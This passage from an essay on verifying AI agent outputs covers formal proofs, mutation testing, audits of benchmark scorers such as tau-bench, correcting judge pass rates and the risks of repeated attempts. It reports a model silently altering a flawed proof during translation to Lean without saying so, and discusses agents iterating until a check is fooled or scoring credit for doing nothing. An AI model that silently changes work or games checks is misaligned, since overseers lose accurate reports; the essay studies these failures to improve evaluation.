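A valid formal proof of a faithfully formalized theorem doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, with an incorrect proof. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

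The researchers found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. The researchers don't claim the paper's argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

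They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so it doesn't show how often a model mistranslates ordinary ones.

### Recomputing the refund

The shop can check its refund in a similar way. A script takes the price and purchase date from the order system, counts 20 days, applies the written rule and gets $48. This check is sound for the claim "the shop owed this amount" if the date is right and the script states the rule correctly. A Lean proof likewise depends on correct definitions and faithful statements.

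The line of code and the date can both be wrong. Someone might write `days < 14` where the policy means `days <= 14`, and every customer who returned an order on day 14 would receive too little. A formal proof that the payment software follows the script's rule would not catch this error. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes, errors in a specification can be as dangerous as errors in a program. The date must also come from the order system, not from the agent. Even so, a manager can check one line of code and one date far more easily than a 40-step run.

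### Which agent tasks admit certificates

The claim that checking is easier than producing holds best where a certificate exists, and that depends on the claim.

| The agent's claim | Certificate | What the certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The workshops fit into two slots | The timetable | Whether the sign-up list is right |
| This function can crash | An input that crashes it | Whether a customer would ever enter it |
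| This function never refunds more than the price | A formal proof | Whether the shop runs the same function |
| The shop owed $48 | The order record and the written rule | Whether the date and the rule are right |
| This apology will satisfy the customer | None | How the customer will react |
| No published trial contradicts this conclusion | None | Every trial that the agent didn't find |

Claims that something exists are usually the easiest to certify, because the thing itself can serve as the certificate. Claims that nothing exists need a theorem that turns a small piece of evidence into a general conclusion, as when an odd cycle of conflicts proves that no timetable with two time slots is possible. With three slots, a timetable is still easy to check, but no known type of short certificate covers every case in which no timetable exists. An agent that reports failure might then have to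 supply a very long proof, or the organisers might have to accept that it searched and found nothing.

Outside mathematics, even a long proof may be impossible. An agent that searches for a contradicting trial and finds none cannot prove that none exists, because it has no complete list of trials.

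## Measuring how often a check is wrong

Most of an agent's claims come without a certificate, so its users have to rely on checks that sometimes err. How far they can rely on a check depends on its false-pass rate (the share of wrong outputs it accepts) and its false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs it rejects). To measure these rates, they have to run the check on outputs they already know to be right or wrong.

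### Planting errors

Software testers have long used mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, to measure how often a test suite misses faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The suite's mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test.

For example, a correct refund function pays the full price if `days <= 14` and 40% of it otherwise, and its tests use returns on days 10 and 45.

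| Change to the function | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|
| `0.4` becomes `0.5` | Yes |
| `<=` becomes `>` | Yes |
| `14` becomes `30` | No |
| `<=` becomes `<` | No |
| `<= 14` becomes `< 15` | No |

The last change makes no difference when days are whole numbers, so no test could detect it. Testers try to exclude such "equivalent" mutants because they would lower the score unfairly. Without this one, the suite scores two out of four. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites evidence that detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults.

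Fault injection applies the same idea to any kind of check. The shop could take a correct refund record, with $48 paid and the right reason given, introduce one error at a time, and see which checks detect it.

| Planted error | Schema | Account compared with report | Reported amount recalculated from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The currency is missing | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The agent reports $48 but pays nothing | Missed | Caught | Missed |
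| The agent pays and reports $120 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The agent pays $48 but cites a 30-day policy | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Each check catches one error in four. If the shop had planted only wrong amounts, the recalculation would have caught all of them, so a detection rate means little without a list of the planted errors.

Published results vary widely. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested the programs that score agents working across several computer applications. Of 135 final checks, 76 used only values computed during the run, so they could accept results that were consistent with each other but wrong. The developers tied the checks to known correct values, then planted errors in 17,857 runs. The checks still missed the errors in 5,929 of those runs (33%).

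Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in systems of cooperating agents. They ran every test three times and took the majority result because agents behave differently from run to run. The best of the ordinary test suites detected 71.7% of the faults by one criterion and 55.9% by a criterion focused on safety. The suites were worst at detecting missing restrictions, catching only 19–28% of them. For example, if someone deleted the shop's rule that refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, a test that checks only whether the customer got the right refund would still pass.

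Even a high score can mislead if the planted errors differ from the ones agents make. La, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *GameEngineBench*, planted 567 faults in correct solutions to game-programming tasks, and their tests caught 550 (97%). They call this figure optimistic because they had used the same faults to find and repair weak tests. Of the 493 real agent submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 (42.4%) failed at least one test that ran a full game session.

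Planted errors can be faulty, as Ballı found when a setting cut off the "wrong" answers in a test of model judges. Someone has to confirm that each planted error is present and makes the output wrong.

### Two controls with known answers

Two controls take much less work than planting errors. An agent that does nothing must fail the check, and the reference solution must pass it. The first control detects a check that accepts everything, and the second detects one that rejects everything.

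Popular benchmarks can give credit to agents that haven't done the tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty responses succeeded on 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. To fail an agent that does nothing, the benchmark would also have to check that the agent told the customer why it refused. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

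Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying an automatic solver that completes every task, to show that the tasks are possible and that the scoring accepts a correct answer. La and colleagues did this for all 110 of their tasks, and their reference solutions passed in all 220 runs. The team also required the unfinished starting code to fail.

A check can pass both controls and still accept wrong outputs. A check that tested only whether the customer had received some money would fail the idle agent and pass the reference refund of $48, but it would also accept a refund of $120.

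### An audit of tau-bench's scoring

In October 2026, Chen's *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* combined such controls with planted defects to audit the tau-bench code that compares the final database state with the required one.

The audit has eight checks. Five concern the database and the scoring process. For instance, scoring a run must not change the database, and scoring it twice must give the same verdict. The other three are known-answer controls: an idle agent must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling of a required output must pass.

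Chen then planted seven classes of defect in the scoring code, including a scorer that passes everything and one that ignores the database. The audit detected every class and raised no false alarms on correct code. Each class had several variants, which Chen planted in the scoring of tau-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a purpose-built example. Of the 57 combinations of variant and setting whose behaviour demonstrably differed from that of correct code, the audit detected 54. The three misses were all the same variant, a scorer that suppresses its own errors. The relevant check can't test anything unless an error is visible, so it recorded "not applicable". Chen wrote all the defects, so this detection rate doesn't estimate what share of unknown defects the audit would find.

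The method did find a real defect in tau-bench's scoring function. To work out the right final state, the function resets the database and carries out a reference list of actions, but it never restores the state the agent left. Its verdict is still correct because it records the agent's result before the reset. Tau-bench's own runner uses that verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the defect doesn't affect its scores.

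Chen's own harness read the database again when it scored each run separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so an agent that did nothing except say goodbye would have passed. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to the benchmark and the second reading to the harness.

Chen could not regenerate the 4,320 affected runs exactly, and instead replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 responses matched the originals character for character. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

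| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1st to 3rd |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2nd to 1st |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3rd to 2nd |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4th, unchanged |

The top two models are too close to separate on 30 tasks, so the correction doesn't establish a winner. But it puts DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about nine percentage points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, whereas their recorded scores were nearly tied. Subtracting the average error from every score would have left them nearly tied.

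The audit did not transfer to a second benchmark, AppWorld. The control that the reference solution must pass needs a correct final state for comparison, and AppWorld creates one only inside its own runs, where an outside program can't access it. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld.

### When the evidence is missing

Replaying old runs depends on having complete records of them. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, ask what can be said when records are incomplete. They compare each stored run with a checklist and label it Pass, Fail or Unknown. If *P* of *N* runs pass and *U* are unknown, the true success rate lies between

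*P*/*N* and (*P* + *U*)/*N*.

The lower end treats every unknown run as a failure, and the upper end treats every one as a success.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| tau3-retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld's reported score could be right, but half of its runs lack the evidence to decide their outcome. Almost all tau3-retail runs have enough evidence, but the reported score is outside the range that evidence allows because the verdicts conflict with the stored records in 24 cases.

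The range does not depend on any assumption about why evidence is missing, which matters because failed runs may well leave poorer records. But *AgentEval* (2026), which uses bounds of the same form, points out that the range holds only if every settled label is correct. If some runs were wrongly labelled Pass, the true rate could lie below the lower end.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how many outputs are right. Suppose it passes 95% of right refunds and 20% of wrong ones, and 65% of refunds pass. Let *t* be the share of right outputs that pass, *f* the false-pass rate and θ the unknown share that is right. The observed pass rate is

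*p* = *t*θ + *f*(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60.

The corrected estimate is that 60% of the refunds are right. Of 1,000 refunds, the check would pass 570 right ones and 80 wrong ones, so about 12% of the accepted refunds would be wrong. The correction improves the estimate for the whole batch but doesn't identify any of the 80 wrong refunds.

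*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians have used since 1978. Without it, the pass rate can be too high or too low, depending on how many outputs are right. For the judge in the example, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 80% of refunds are right and too low when more than 80% are. If 90% were right, the judge would pass 87.5%.

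Estimating *t* and *f* adds uncertainty because the shop has to use a sample that people have checked. With a sample of 100 right and 100 wrong refunds, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the 60% estimate an uncertainty of between five and six percentage points in either direction, no matter how many other refunds the judge assesses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *t* − *f* is small. In Li's tests, GPT-5 mini typically accepted 87% of successful code changes (*t*) and 66% of failed ones (*f*), a difference of 0.21. Because the correction divides by this difference, an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate.

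The correction can also fail when the judge reports no problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that had detected only about one in five known defect patterns and reported no defects in one batch. The paper concludes that such a result sets no limit on the true defect rate. This holds because the one-in-five figure counts patterns, not outputs, and a judge that never recognises a pattern will report 0% however common it is. If the judge were instead known to catch 20% of the defective outputs in that batch, reporting none in 300 outputs would mean that at most about 5% were defective.

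Most uses of the correction assume that the error rates stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and listed this assumption as a limitation. The assumption is especially risky when comparing agents. Suppose two agents are each right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct refunds from each. If it also accepts 10% of one agent's wrong refunds and 30% of the other's, their pass rates will be 61% and 69%.

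Estimating the rates separately for each group removes this bias but increases the uncertainty. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did so, a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions shrank to 3.2, with an interval that included zero.

### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose the shop gives a check 300 refunds that it knows to be wrong, and the check rejects them all. The false-pass rate could still be above zero. If it is *f*, the chance of seeing no false pass in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

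*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a check catches all 300 errors in a sample, it misses at most about 1% of such errors, with 95% confidence. With 30 errors the limit is nearly 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The limit applies only to errors like the ones in the sample. If all 300 were refunds with wrong amounts, the result doesn't measure how often the check misses false explanations.

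The errors an auditor can find also depend on which outputs the auditor examines. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures. As the paper acknowledges, this can reveal successes that the benchmarks wrongly rejected but not failures that they wrongly accepted.

Reviewing accepted outputs shows what share of them are wrong. The false-pass rate is different: it is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts. If 99% of refunds are right, a judge that accepts 20% of the wrong ones will have only about 0.2% errors among its passes. An audit of those passes would make the judge look excellent, but more errors would get through if the agent made more mistakes on harder cases.

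### Errors in the reference labels

All these calculations assume that somebody's verdicts are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if human labels contain errors, a judge's measured error rates describe how often it disagrees with the annotator, rather than how often it is wrong.

Even rare human labeling errors can distort the measured false-pass rate. Suppose 90% of refunds are right, and a clerk mislabels 5% of right refunds and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 refunds, the clerk will label 140 as wrong, but 45 of those will be right. A perfect judge would accept these 45 and so appear to have a false-pass rate of 32%.

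The bias can also go the other way. If the clerk and the judge both assume a 30-day limit, they'll agree on the same wrong refunds, and the measured false-pass rate will be too low. The paper shows how to correct for human errors when their rates are known, but the method assumes that the human's and the judge's errors are independent given whether the output is right, which isn't true when both misread the policy in the same way.

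One remedy is to recheck the cases where the judge and the label disagree, but this can only raise the judge's score, because it never finds cases where the judge and the annotator made the same mistake. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked 46 disagreements about the role of sentences in arguments. Many of the models' supposed errors were annotation errors, though most were real model errors.

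*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a fairer procedure. From a subset of 990 items, people reviewed every item that at least one of two judges had apparently got wrong, and a sample of those that both had apparently got right. The reviewers couldn't see the original labels.

### Is a small, known error rate good enough?

The shop could reasonably accept an imperfect check. If 1% of its refunds are $72 too high, the errors cost an average of 72 cents per refund, which is probably less than paying a clerk to review each one. Banks and insurers accept known losses for the same reason.

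The reasoning holds for routine refunds, where each error costs little and the average is what matters, but it is weaker for comparing agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. The errors may therefore not have favoured any particular agent, but the order of agents with close scores is still weak evidence of which is better.

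The reasoning fails when someone uses the check to choose among many attempts. Suppose a check has a false-pass rate of 5%, and an agent makes 100 independent attempts at a task it cannot do. The chance that at least one wrong attempt passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If a check has a false-pass rate of 5% and an agent makes 100 independent wrong attempts, five will pass on average. With a false-pass rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is still 63%. The check is equally accurate on every attempt, but a system that keeps trying until something passes will nearly always return a wrong answer.

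Real attempts are rarely independent. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, a check that always gives the same verdict on the same output will reject all 100 attempts or accept them all. An agent that sees each verdict and revises its work could gradually find what the check overlooks, and so get a wrong output accepted more often than it would if the attempts were independent.

### Research on repeated attempts

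*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one right answer keeps rising with the number of attempts, but benefiting from this requires a check precise enough to pick out a right answer among many wrong ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the simplest case, in which a system submits a randomly chosen attempt from those that passed. If each attempt is right with probability *q*, then after *N* attempts the chance of submitting a right answer is

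(*tq*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ), where *s* = *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

Here *s* is the chance that any one attempt passes. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches *tq*/*s*, the share of passing attempts that are right. More attempts cannot raise the result above this ceiling. The table gives the ceiling for a check that passes 95% of right answers.

| Attempts that are right | Ceiling with 20% false passes | With 5% | With 1% |
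|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 68% | 91% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 49% |

Extra attempts therefore help least on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that seem to need them most.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs for small programming problems and accepted those that passed a benchmark's original tests. They then ran a much more thorough set of tests on the accepted programs. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

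Iyengar confirmed a related finding, that wrong answers from stronger models are more likely to pass tests. This and the previous finding can both be true because stronger models give fewer wrong answers. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, about 30% of its passes are wrong. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass, only about 7% of its passes are wrong.

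*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human review of maths solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The reviewers rejected 28% of the solutions when the model had needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Some of the rejected solutions may have had the right final answer but faulty reasoning. Two model judges also rejected more solutions as the number of attempts rose, but they rejected only 13% and 24% when the model had needed five to eight.

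### Whether more checking helps

Asking more judges, or asking the same judge more often, helps only if the errors differ between judgments. In one set of maths answers that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight model judges.

Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts can make a judge's passes less reliable. Suppose a judge accepts each right answer 90% of the time. Among the wrong answers, 30% are plausible enough for it to accept 80% of the time, and it always rejects the rest. A single verdict then accepts 90% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. A majority of many verdicts accepts nearly all the right answers and nearly 30% of the wrong ones, because it accepts nearly all the plausible ones. False passes increase by about a quarter, but correct passes increase by only about a ninth. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition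 for this effect on the maths questions but not on a set of science questions.

Adding tests has similar limits when the test writer shares the agent's mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave models programming tasks with a false premise and had a model write tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. Using more than five tests reduced wrong choices by at most about three percentage points, and on one benchmark by less than half a point.

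A different check, used only once, is more effective. Suppose the shop has a second check that also has a 5% false-pass rate, and the two checks' errors are independent. If the agent may retry up to 100 times until an answer passes both checks, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is still about 22%. If the agent retries against only the first check, and the shop then runs the second check once on the answer that passed and sends any failure to a clerk, the chance is about 5%.

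The shop can also decide in advance how many attempts to allow. Iyengar estimated the error rates of the models and checks from a small set of labelled attempts, then used them to choose which models to run, how many attempts to allow and how much checking to do. On new tasks, these plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one setting.
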